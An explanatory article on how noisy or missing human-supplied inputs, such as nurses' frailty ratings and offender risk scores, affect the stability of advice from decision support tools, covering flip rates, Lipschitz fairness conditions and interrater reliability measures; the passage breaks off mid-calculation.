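# Robustness to incomplete and noisy input in AI decision support

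## What robustness means when a system informs a decision

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, a category or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, die or be readmitted. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) discusses two settings outside medicine. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial weigh the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Call workers in child welfare weigh the risk to a child when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

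People supply much of the input to decision support systems. Nurses rate patients, interviewers tick boxes and applicants fill in forms, and all of them sometimes misjudge, mistype or leave a line blank. Input noise is variation in a recorded input that does not reflect a difference in the case, such as two raters scoring the same person differently. Robustness is how little a system's accuracy and advice worsen when inputs are noisy or missing.

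*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covered 274 publications and identified eight meanings of robustness, including robustness to wrong labels in the training data and to a move from one hospital to another. Two of the eight, robustness to accidental alterations and to missing data, concern the input at the moment of use. The review classes deliberate alterations separately as adversarial attacks. These are a different subject because they call for defences against an opponent.

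### A hospital tool as an example

An invented hospital wants to visit some patients at home after discharge, in the hope of preventing a readmission. Its tool uses two inputs. *F* is a frailty rating, which a nurse marks on a line from 0 to 10, and *A* is the number of times the patient was in hospital last year. The tool combines them as

log-odds of readmission = −4 + 0.4*F* + 0.5*A*

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. The risk equals 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The hospital has chosen a cut-off of 20%, and the tool advises a visit when the risk is at or above it.

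The same error in a nurse's frailty rating can change the advice for one patient and not for another. For a patient with two admissions, a rating of 4 gives log-odds of −1.4 and a risk of 19.8%, so the advice is no visit. A rating of 5 gives log-odds of −1.0 and a risk of 26.9%, so the advice is a visit. The advice changes at a rating of about 4.03. A patient with no admissions needs a rating above 6.5 to get a visit, while a patient with six gets one at any rating.

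Besides raters disagreeing, a clerk can mistype a value, or a value can be out of date, as when the admissions count predates the patient's latest stay. A value can also be missing, which is worse if the software reads the blank as zero without warning. Suppose most nurses would give this patient a 5, so that the first row below is the correct record.

| What happened | *F* | *A* | Risk | Advice |
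|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 5 | 2 | 26.9% | Visit |
| Another nurse rated lower | 4 | 2 | 19.8% | No visit |
| A clerk typed 0.5 for 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.7% | No visit |
| The admissions count was out of date | 5 | 1 | 18.2% | No visit |
| Software read a blank rating as zero | 0 | 2 | 4.7% | No visit |

The typing error and the blank produce the scores furthest from the truth, and a simple check could catch either. Nobody can catch the second nurse's 4 by looking at it, because 4 is a reasonable rating.

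*An interrater reliability analysis of preoperative mortality risk calculators* found poor to moderate agreement between raters on three calculators that estimate the risk of death before elective high-risk surgery, and called for calculators that rely less on inputs that are open to interpretation. A review of standards, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, reports a recommendation to include an input only if clinicians agree on it well beyond chance. It also notes that developers report the measurement error of their inputs poorly.

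### Average accuracy and the advice for one case

Official definitions of robustness tend to concern performance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, uses an international standard's definition of robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) express a similar idea mathematically in *Robust Processing and Learning*, an overview for wireless engineers. Let h(ξ) measure how bad a system's errors are when some uncertain factor, such as an input, takes the value ξ. The system is robust if a small change in ξ produces only a small change in h, and if h stays below a tolerance *t* for every ξ in the expected range.

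If h is the share of wrong advice over a whole ward, a tool can pass both parts of that test while individual patients gain and lose their visits with each new rating. Detecting this requires measuring a second property, output stability, which is how little the output for one case changes when its input changes in ways that should not matter. The usual summary over many cases is the flip rate, the share of cases whose advice changes when someone re-rates or perturbs the input.

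Simple bookkeeping separates the two properties. *TIVS* (2026), a paper on language models that process images, counts the cases that go from right to wrong under a change of input (call them spoiled) and the cases that go from wrong to right (repaired). For yes-or-no advice on *M* cases:

change in accuracy = (repaired − spoiled) / *M*

flip rate = (repaired + spoiled) / *M*

Suppose a tool is right about 700 of 1,000 cases, and noise makes 80 of its right answers wrong and 80 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 70%, but the flip rate, the share of cases whose answer changes, is 16%. The flip rate could reach 60% at the same accuracy if all 300 wrong answers became right and 300 right answers became wrong. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, it could reach 20% without changing accuracy. When there are more than two categories of advice, *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual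 Weight Readers* (2026) also includes in the flip rate cases that move from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

This cancelling happens in practice. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested eight language models on exam questions with and without about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front. Each model attempted each question 20 times with the padding and 20 times without. On MMLU-Pro, which consists of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy stayed at 78.0%. Yet its accuracy on a single question moved by 4.3 points on average, after correcting for chance variation between attempts, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. An unchanged average is therefore poor evidence that answers to individual questions are stable, though these figures do not predict what a hospital would see, because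 random padding is very different from a misjudged frailty score.

There is comparable evidence from medicine, though it concerns the training of models rather than noise in their inputs. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several models 100 times each on fresh samples of 500 simulated patients. A logistic regression and a two-layer neural network were almost equally accurate, at 73.4% and 73.0%. But for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the central 95% of the logistic regression's risk estimates spanned 26 percentage points, while the neural network's spanned 49.

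### Arguments for stable advice

The most direct argument for robustness is that noise carries no information about the case. If only the nurse differs, nothing about the patient has changed that could justify different advice.

Noise in a rating is a good reason to improve the rating and to give noisier inputs less weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring every small change. A tool that receives a frailty rating has no information about how the rating was made. A rise from 4 to 5 may mean that the nurse was stricter or that the patient is weaker, and the formula responds the same way to both. Ignoring the rating would remove the noise, but it would also remove everything the nurse noticed.

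An evaluation should weigh flips in the advice by their consequences as well as count them. A sensible cut-off is the risk at which a visit's benefit equals its price, so neither piece of advice can be badly wrong for patients near it. Suppose that this risk is 20% and that the benefit rises in proportion to the risk. Visiting the patient at 19.8% then wastes 1% of the price of a visit. But noise can also flip the advice for patients whose risk, calculated from correct inputs, is further from the cut-off. If the right frailty score is 5 and the nurse marks 4, the hospital withholds a visit worth about a third more than it costs.

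A second argument is that similar cases should get similar advice, an idea *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects with Aristotle's "justice as consistency". Suppose two equally frail patients leave the ward on the same day, but only one gets a visit because different nurses rated them. The other has a complaint even if she stays well and never needed a visit, since the hospital can give her no reason for the difference. Unlike the first argument, this one still applies at the cut-off, where the expected harm from a flipped recommendation is close to zero. However, it requires only consistency, so a tool that denied both patients a visit they needed would satisfy it.

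Unstable advice also affects the people who have to use it or live with the result. Coston and colleagues call a tool reliable when its output is "repeatable, consistent, and stable" across users and occasions, and they treat this as one of the minimum conditions for using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. A nurse who has seen the advice change after a second rating has reason to discount it next time. Miller and Blume make a related point that unstable predictions would be a good reason for doctors to distrust risk scores, though people often attribute such distrust to poor technical knowledge or resistance to change. A patient who appeals against unstable advice may win largely by chance, without anyone having found a mistake.

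People need advice that stays stable under noise but changes when someone contests a result by correcting a fact. Suppose the patient with a frailty of 4 shows that she had three admissions last year, not two. Her risk is then 28.9%, and the advice ought to change. A tool smoothed so heavily that one admission made no difference would be very stable, but it would make her correction pointless. Coston and colleagues also distinguish validity, whether a tool predicts what it claims to predict, from reliability. In their example, a model trained on re-arrests can look accurate about re-arrest but be quite wrong about who commits crimes, and making it more stable would not fix that.

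### The Lipschitz condition

Mathematicians have a standard way to say that small changes in an input may cause only small changes in an output. A function satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*,

distance between the outputs ≤ *L* × distance between the inputs

where *L* is a fixed constant. The smaller *L* is, the steadier the function. It is a stronger demand than continuity, which rules out sudden jumps but sets no single limit on how steeply the output may climb.

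The hospital's risk score meets the condition. For a fixed number of admissions, the risk changes with frailty at a rate of 0.4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. That rate is highest at a risk of 50%, where it is 10 percentage points per point of frailty, so *L* is 0.1. The increase from 19.8% to 26.9% is within this limit.

The advice does not meet this condition for any constant. A mark at 4.03 gives no visit and a mark at 4.04 gives a visit, although the two are a tenth of a millimetre apart on a ten-centimetre line. Marks on opposite sides of the cut-off can be closer still, with no minimum distance between them. The same is true of any yes-or-no rule with a cut-off on a continuous input.

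Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made the condition the basis of a definition of fairness. They start from a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) that expresses how alike two people are for the task at hand, and they get round the jump by letting the classifier draw lots. Each person receives a probability of each outcome, and the condition is

*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

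*Mx* is the set of probabilities for person *x*, and *D* measures the distance between two such sets. With two possible outcomes and the simplest choice of *D*, this distance is the difference between the two people's chances of a visit. The condition has no separate constant because the scale of *d* already accounts for it. The institution may choose the classifier that best serves its purposes among those that meet the condition, and the paper shows that it can find this classifier by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

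In the hospital, such a rule might raise the chance of a visit linearly from zero at a risk of 10% to 100% at a risk of 30%. The patient with two admissions would then have a 49% chance of a visit at a frailty of 4 and an 84% chance at a frailty of 5. The one-point difference in frailty would raise the chance by 35 percentage points, rather than from zero to 100%.

Whether the rule meets the condition depends on how the hospital defines *d*. If it counts the whole frailty scale as a distance of 1, one point is a distance of 0.1, and the gap of more than 0.35 between the two chances is far larger than the condition allows. If it sets one point at a distance of 0.5, the same rule meets the condition.

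Drawing lots suits the problem that Dwork and colleagues address, fairness between different people, better than it suits robustness. If a nurse entered the same patient twice with identical ratings, the tool could recommend a visit the first time and not the second, so the lottery would introduce the variation that the hospital wants to remove. The paper also measures distance between individuals rather than between the records that describe them. When one patient is given two different ratings, the distance is zero because she is the same person, yet the tool receives two different numbers. For decision support, the condition is most useful as a requirement on the score that the user sees. The yes-or-no advice needs a different measure, and the flip rate is the natural one.

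### Cut-offs and constant outputs

Any cut-off produces flips, so a flip rate of zero is seldom a sensible target. The number of flips depends largely on how many patients are near the cut-off. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* compared QRISK3, a British calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk, with a model that also allowed for differences between medical practices, using a treatment threshold of 10%. The second model moved 19.7% of the patients whom QRISK3 put between 8.5% and 9.5% to above the threshold, but practically none of those below 6.5%. These flips came from a change of model rather than noise in the inputs, but in both cases patients near the threshold are the most likely to flip.

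How close a risk estimate is to the decision threshold can matter more than how much the estimate changes. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, applied five models to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg and used a threshold of 2%. Two versions of logistic regression separated patients with and without clots equally well, but they estimated one patient's risk at 1.1% and 2.8%, which led to opposite advice. Another patient's estimates ranged from 3% to 37% across the five models, but all led to the same decision. Someone comparing only the estimates would worry about the second patient, whose variation would not show up in a comparison of the advice alone. A doctor who reads both the estimate and the recommendation has reason to care about changes in either.

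Perfect stability is easy to achieve. A tool that advises a visit for everybody never changes its advice, and Dwork and colleagues point out that giving every person the same probabilities always satisfies their condition. A stability figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure. The results of Zhang and colleagues include a milder example. GPT-4.1 looked very stable on one especially hard exam, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly, so it had little room to get worse.

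### What counts as a small change

The discussion so far has relied on the word "small", but some changes that look small on a form are clinically large. One of the six inputs to the models for blood clots in the leg was the result of a D-dimer test, a blood test for traces of clotting, recorded as yes or no. About 35% of patients with a positive result had a clot, compared with about 3% of those with a negative result. If we measure distance by counting the boxes that differ, a changed D-dimer result is as small as a changed entry for sex, yet a tool that barely reacted to a changed D-dimer result would be dangerous.

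The choice of distance therefore largely determines the conclusion before any testing. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes the definition by Dwork and colleagues as appealing, but raises the question of what it means for two people to be similar, which the definition leaves open. Technical choices that look harmless can determine how similar two people are judged to be. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference in two applicants' job experience by the largest such difference in the dataset. If the largest difference is ten years, two applicants who differ by two years are 0.2 apart. If a new applicant increases the largest difference to forty years, the same two applicants are only 0.05 apart, even though neither has changed.

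The distance measure has to come from outside the model. If distance is defined as the change in the model's own log-odds, every model passes the Lipschitz test, including one with absurd weights. In the hospital's formula, for example, one admission would count as the same size of change as 1.25 points of frailty, because the model gives them equal weight. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the distance measure or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their approach.

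For input noise, two ratings can count as close if competent nurses would routinely give both to the same patient. A change well beyond that range can be treated as real until someone shows otherwise. A hospital can therefore measure what counts as a small change by having several nurses rate the same patients. This measurement does not settle how alike two different patients are, which remains a question of values.

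## Measuring how noisy the human assessments are

To find out how much its nurses disagree, the hospital must have two or more of them rate the same patients independently. Organisations seldom do this. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's briefing *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites a review in which fewer than 4% of studies of risk tools for offenders examined agreement between raters. A buyer needs to know the tool's field reliability, which is the agreement between raters in routine work, but often has only the figure in the manual, which tends to come from research or training.

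### Rating the same people twice

Van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues (2012), in *Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment*, describe a study that a hospital could copy. They tested RISc, an interview-based assessment that Dutch probation officers use to classify offenders as being at low, medium or high risk of reconviction. They picked 38 certified officers at random and paired them at random within each probation organisation. One officer read the offender's file, held the interview and scored the form as usual. The other later repeated all of this with the same offender, and the two were told not to discuss the case. Ninety offenders agreed to take part, and 75 had two usable assessments. The study was costly because one RISc takes four to five hours. The justice ministry paid for the officers' time, and each offender received €25.

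The hospital should likewise draw its sample at random from recent discharges, including those at night and at weekends. The raters should be the nurses who normally do the job, working with the usual form in the usual time. The second nurse should talk to the patient separately, because much of the noise arises in that conversation. Patients who are hard to rate should stay in the sample. *Validation of the clinical frailty score (CFS) in French language*, for example, reports on 40 intensive-care patients, but the researchers left out six because one or more raters knew too little to give a score, so the reliability figures describe only the 34 patients who were easier to rate.

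If the gap between the two ratings is long, the person may change in between. In one earlier study of a Canadian tool the average gap was 365 days, so nobody could tell disagreement between raters from change in the person. The Dutch gap averaged 31 days, longer than planned, but van der Knaap and colleagues argue that the problems RISc records rarely disappear by themselves in a month. Frailty after an acute illness can change much faster, so the hospital's two ratings should fall on the same day. A short gap makes the first interview easier to remember, and *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* points out that someone who remembers it may try to match the earlier answers or deliberately change them. Varying which nurse goes first will at least keep the hospital from mistaking an effect of the second interview for a difference between nurses.

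### Exact agreement, kappa, ICC and SEM

Suppose the first eight patients in the hospital's study receive these frailty ratings, rounded to whole points.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Second nurse | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Exact agreement is the share of patients who get the same rating twice, here three of the eight, or 38%. It is easy to understand, but it counts a one-point difference the same as a three-point difference, and it depends on how many levels the scale has.

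Kappa measures agreement on categories and allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a score of 5 or more counts as frail, the first nurse calls five patients frail and the second calls three frail. They agree on six of the eight, or 75%. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree 47% of the time, so kappa is 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For scales with several steps, weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

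Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly everyone falls into one category. If two nurses each call 5% of patients frail and agree on 92% of patients, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. A similar effect probably explains the few low kappas in *Interrater reliability of the BelRAI Social Supplement in Flanders, Belgium*, a study of a home-care assessment in which some items had almost the same answer for everybody. It is best to report kappa and raw agreement together.

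The other two measures use the size of the differences. Rating reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between patients, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual estimate of it:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + noise variance)

The eight pairs give a variance of 3 between patients and a noise variance of 1, so the ICC is 3/4, or 0.75. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between one rating and the average that many nurses would give the same patient. It is the square root of the noise variance, and it follows from the ICC and the standard deviation (SD) of the ratings:

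SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

The total variance is 4, so the SD is 2, and the SEM is 2 × √0.25 = 1 point. We can also calculate the SEM directly from the differences between each patient's two ratings. The average squared difference is 16/8 = 2. We halve this because each difference contains two nurses' errors, then take the square root, which again gives 1 point.

If the errors are normally distributed, an SEM of 1 means that about a third of single ratings lie more than a point from the patient's average. Two nurses would differ by more than a point on nearly half of all patients, because both ratings contain error.

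Statistical software offers several ICCs, which can give different values for the same data. Some measure the reliability of a single rating, others that of an average. If one rating has an ICC of 0.75, the mean of two has 0.86, but the first figure applies to a tool that receives one nurse's rating. The software also distinguishes consistency from absolute agreement. If one nurse always marks exactly a point below the other, the ICC for consistency is 1, because both rank the patients identically. The ICC for absolute agreement counts the one-point difference as disagreement. The hospital should use the ICC for absolute agreement, because the hospital's formula depends on the mark itself.

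The ICC also depends on who the patients are. On a ward where everyone is about equally frail, the variance between patients might be 1 instead of 3. The same nurses making the same errors would then have an ICC of 0.5, while their SEM would still be 1 point. *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* reports an ICC of only 0.51 for the total score when 33 ward staff rated eight written cases. Those cases were rather alike, with average totals between 18.4 and 25.0, which alone would lower the ICC. The SEM is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how far off a score may be, and it transfers better from one ward to another.

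Small studies leave both measures uncertain. In the French validation study, the ICC between nurses was 0.76, close to the hospital's, but with 34 patients the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.87. With an SD of 2, that interval corresponds to an SEM from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

### Where the noise comes from

Vague questions are an obvious source of noise. In the Dutch study, officers' agreement on individual items about alcohol ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, measured by kappa or a similar statistic. On items about thinking and behaviour, such as impulsivity, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. The Bureau of Justice Assistance suggests replacing such items with facts where possible. For example, staff could record whether a prisoner has had any visits instead of judging whether he is a "social isolate". That would improve agreement, but a prisoner whose family lives far away may have no visits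 without being isolated.

Raters also differ in how they handle missing information. In *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*, Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues gave 167 correctional staff, at the end of a three-day course, the same written description of an offender. Each of them scored the 54 items of the LSI-R, a widely used risk assessment. On the item asking whether the offender relies on social assistance, 57% marked that they had too little information, 23% answered no, 7% answered yes and 13% left it blank. They had all read the same text, so a clearer rule about missing information would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

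In an interview the information itself varies, because a patient may tell one nurse about her falls and not the next. Flaatten, Guidet and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of the Clinical Frailty Scale in very elderly ICU patients*, had two staff members independently rate 1,923 intensive-care patients aged 80 or over on a nine-point scale. Weighted kappa was 0.85 when both raters relied on the patient, and 0.89 when both relied on the family or when both relied on hospital records. This small gap suggests that very ill patients are not always the best source of information about their own health. People may also hold back when an answer can count against them. Palo Alto University's *But Does It Actually Work?*, a digest of research on offender assessment, notes that research participants usually have anonymity and nothing to lose, while assessments in the field are done to decide what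 happens to the person.

Training and professional background also affect agreement. Flaatten and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.87 between two physicians, but 0.77 to 0.80 between a physician and a nurse. If both professions fill in the hospital's form, a study that pairs only nurses will underestimate the noise. The Bureau of Justice Assistance also lists workload and available time among the causes, but does not say how much they contribute. The hospital can find out by recording the shift and the number of patients on the ward with each rating.

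Data-entry errors should be counted separately from errors of judgment. If a clerk typed 0.5 instead of 5 in one of 100 pairs, that slip would add about 0.1 to a noise variance of 1. Someone should check the largest differences against the original forms. The paper forms must also be entered in the usual way, because if researchers type them in with special care, the study will miss the clerks' errors.

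### Consistent leniency and severity

Random error raises the ratings of some patients and lowers those of others, whereas a severe rater finds nearly everybody frailer than her colleagues do. Asking the same nurse to rate again reduces random error but not her severity. Severity also affects fairness, since a severe rater's patients all gain an advantage over those of a lenient colleague.

Some of the largest known differences between evaluators concern the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a clinician scores 20 items from an interview and files. In *Do Some Evaluators Report Consistently Higher or Lower PCL-R Scores Than Others?*, Boccaccini, Turner and Murrie (2008) analysed the scores of 321 sex offenders whom 20 evaluators had screened for civil commitment (detention in a secure facility after the sentence ends). Differences between evaluators accounted for more than 30%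 of the variation in scores. Two of the busiest evaluators gave average scores almost 10 points apart on a 40-point scale.

Such averages can mislead if one evaluator sees worse cases. A later study of 558 offenders and 14 evaluators in Texas, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training*, checked for this with a questionnaire that the offenders had filled in about themselves. Self-reported antisocial traits were similar across the groups each evaluator assessed, yet the evaluators' average scores ranged from 13.8 to 30.7. Differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in total scores. Among the 11 evaluators who reported formal training, the share was 20% or less for every score. This is only weak evidence that training helps, because leaving out the other three also removed the most unusual evaluators.

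Severity can depend on the rater's role as well as her temperament. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review identical case files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. Hospital nurses don't work for opposing sides, but a nurse who knows that a high rating leads to a home visit may be inclined to give a high rating to a patient she worries about. A study in which the ratings don't affect care would miss this effect.

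Evaluators can agree closely. *Interrater Reliability of Psychopathy Checklist–Revised* (Dåderman and Hellström, 2018) studied the same checklist in routine forensic psychiatric evaluations and found an ICC of 0.89 for the total score. Disagreement among raters contributed at most 5% of the variation in total and subscale scores. The checklist alone therefore cannot explain the Texas results, and an organisation has to measure how much its own raters disagree.

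Separating consistent differences between raters from random error depends on the study's design. *Risk Classification Instrument for Orofacial Myofunctional Disorders*, a reliability study of a screening tool for children, used a different second rater for each age group. It acknowledges that this made a rater's own tendencies inseparable from the effects of age, and recommends that all raters assess a common set of cases. The hospital could have every nurse rate the same 20 patients, or at least rotate the pairs so that each nurse works with many others. Suppose consistent differences between nurses make up 0.36 of the noise variance of 1. The nurses' personal averages then have an SD of 0.6 points, and if they all adopted one standard, the remaining random error would still give an SEM of 0.8 points.

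No measure of agreement can detect an error that all the raters share. If every nurse underrates frailty in cheerful patients, their ratings will agree and still be wrong. *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* (Labrecque, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) tested trained raters on a successor to the LSI-R and found adequate to strong agreement, but accuracy that varied widely across items. To check for shared errors, the hospital could have a geriatrician examine some of the patients in depth and compare her findings with the nurses' ratings.

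### Field reliability in practice

Evaluators can disagree often even when the ICC is high, as happened with the Static-99, which courts and prisons use to assess sexual offenders. In *Implications of Static-99 field reliability findings for score use and reporting*, Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues (2012) compared two evaluators' routine scores for each of 600 offenders in Texas and 135 in New Jersey. The ICCs were 0.79 in Texas and 0.88 in New Jersey, both excellent by a common rule of thumb. Yet the two evaluators gave different totals to about 45% of offenders in each state.

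The two results are compatible, because the ICC compares the noise with the spread of the group's scores. When offenders' scores vary widely, frequent one-point differences between evaluators hardly reduce it. But each Static-99 total is interpreted differently, and Boccaccini and colleagues warn that one point can have substantial consequences for a decision. The ICC was clearly higher in New Jersey, although evaluators there disagreed about as often, so even comparing ICCs can be a poor way to judge how often scores differ. A report on rating noise should therefore show how many pairs of scores differed by one point, by two and by more.

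It should also show whether the noise changes along the scale. Rice, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Does field reliability for Static-99 scores decrease as scores increase?*, compared the first and most recent scores of 21,983 offenders. The scores were identical for more than 60% of those who first scored 2 or lower, but for only about 40% of those who first scored 6. In the high-risk range, about 30% of pairs differed by two points or more. Some of these differences may reflect real change between the two dates, and some may arise because the first rater scored many of the people with high first scores too high. Still, high scores are the ones that can lead to intensive supervision or civil commitment, and a single SEM for the whole scale would understate the noise in them.

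Risk assessment tools are often less reliable in the field than their manuals report. Miller, Kimonis and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, found ICCs of 0.78 for the Static-99, 0.74 for a Minnesota screening tool and 0.60 for the PCL-R, all lower than the manuals' figures. This order would make sense if judgement is the main source of noise, since the PCL-R asks for judgements of personality, while the Static-99 relies mostly on recorded facts. The systematic review *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* reports that two researchers with long experience of one tool reached a weighted kappa of 0.93 over 50 cases, while 33 trained practitioners reached 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. The size of this gap is uncertain because the practitioners' figures come from only two cases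 and the two groups' kappas are of different types.

The Swedish result for the PCL-R is not the only exception. *Field inter-rater reliability of the psychopathy checklist–revised* reports on Canadian prisoners whom staff assessed at intake and again on transfer to a treatment centre. Agreement was slightly better than in the checklist's manual. The paper stresses the importance of training and consultation.

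Agreement between raters on frailty, the closest real counterpart to the hospital's input, also varies from one setting to another. In the study by Flaatten and colleagues, the ICC was 0.93 and the SD 1.76, which gives an SEM of about 0.5 points. Their cross-table of scores shows that the two raters gave identical ratings to 76% of patients, differed by one point for 20% and differed by more for 3%. They disagreed about whether a patient was frail, with the cutoff at a score of 5, in about 6% of cases. Oki, Hamasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical frailty assessment might be associated with mortality in incident dialysis patients*, had two nurses apply the same scale to the records of 155 patients starting dialysis. The ICC was 0.80, and the nurses disagreed about whether a patient was frail in 14% of cases. Kappa for that division was 0.64, because nurses labelling patients at random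 in the same proportions would have agreed about 61% of the time.

Raters can also agree well on a total score but very poorly on some of its items. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, staff of psychiatric units and child-protection institutions rated written cases. Their agreement was good on the total and excellent on the risk level, but the ICC for one of the 12 items was about zero. This may do little harm if a tool uses only the total, but a model that takes each item as a separate input would receive one that is nearly all noise.

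An organisation can also use item-level results to decide what to repair. *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems*, which extracted data from Norwegian child-welfare files, first had two people code the same 20 cases. Average agreement was 86.9%, but 13 variables fell below 80%. The study dropped three of these, reworded the other ten, improved the coding manual and repeated the test on 42 cases.

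### Vignettes, recordings and notes in place of real cases

Written cases are popular because they are cheap and many people can rate the same one. In the LSI-R study, 86% of the 167 trainees put the offender in the same risk category, but they had just finished the course, and someone had already gathered and arranged the facts for them. As Lowenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, a true test would need raters to collect the information independently. With only one offender, there is also no variance between cases, so nobody can compute an ICC. The Bureau of Justice Assistance cites a later LSI-R study that found an ICC of 0.65.

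The way researchers summarise vignette ratings can hide noise as well. Young and Smithard (2020), in *The Clinical Frailty Scale*, asked 124 hospital staff to rate seven written cases and found broad agreement, with the professions' median scores differing by at most one point in six cases. But a median over dozens of people cancels most of their individual errors, while a patient is rated by one person, whose score may be far from their profession's median.

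Having two assessors share an interview also leaves out some of the noise. In the Flemish home-care study, two assessors rated each of 52 adults simultaneously, and 82% of items showed substantial to almost perfect agreement. Because both assessors heard the same answers to the same questions, this figure measures how similarly they interpret an interview. Separate visits might have produced different answers.

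Agreement is not always higher, however, when raters work from substitutes for a live interview. *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment* reviews studies of a tool for partner violence in which ICCs for the numerical score were usually between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study the second rater had only the first rater's notes, and the ICC fell to 0.29. Much of that disagreement probably arose because the notes left out information. Van der Knaap and colleagues also compared their results with those for a very similar British tool, whose assessors had watched filmed interviews with actors. The Dutch officers, who each held a separate interview, agreed about as well as the British assessors on the total score and somewhat better on its sections. The hospital therefore can't correct a figure from vignettes or recordings by applying a standard discount.

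### Disagreement that is not error

All four measures treat any difference between raters as noise, including differences the raters could defend. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model answers to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. The pooled ICC was still only 0.269, so about 73% of the variation in a single rating came from something other than differences between the answers. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings had an ICC of 0.525.

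Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for making the limits of AI clear, including 163 of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4. She later said in an interview that she gave high marks only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect coherent clinical philosophies, and that an average of the ratings may match nobody's judgement.

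The evidence for that conclusion is good on this one question but weaker overall. People can give principled reasons for a rating that partly reflected their mood. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study did not measure how often they would have disagreed with themselves. There were also only three psychiatrists, and they rated pieces of text rather than patients.

In child welfare, Kang and Poertner (2006), in *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Illinois Structured Decision Support Protocol*, found that 41 caseworkers agreed poorly on how far to intervene in three written cases. The caseworkers' decisions did not seem to follow from the risk factors they had identified or the level of risk they perceived. One explanation in the study is that the caseworkers relied on experience or personal values. If so, defining each risk factor more clearly would have done little to make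 their decisions more consistent.

The hospital can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking some nurses to rate the same written cases again a few weeks later. If a nurse rates the same case differently the second time, that is random error. If two nurses each repeat their earlier ratings but differ from one another, they probably define frailty differently. One may count confusion and living alone as frailty even in a patient who walks well, while the other considers only physical strength. Both may have good clinical reasons, and more practice will not resolve the difference. For this tool, though, all the nurses should use the definition that the developers' raters used, because the weight of 0.4 in the formula was fitted to ratings based on it.

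## Working out how far input noise changes the advice

The hospital can use the SEM from its double-rating study to work out how often the advice would have been different if another nurse had done the rating. The hospital's formula is simple enough for a direct calculation. A more complicated model needs a simulation, but the reasoning is the same.

### From the SEM to the flip rate

The calculation starts by finding the rating *F* at which the risk equals the 20% cut-off. A risk of 20% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386. For a patient with two admissions, the formula reduces to −3 + 0.4*F*, which equals −1.386 when *F* is 4.03.

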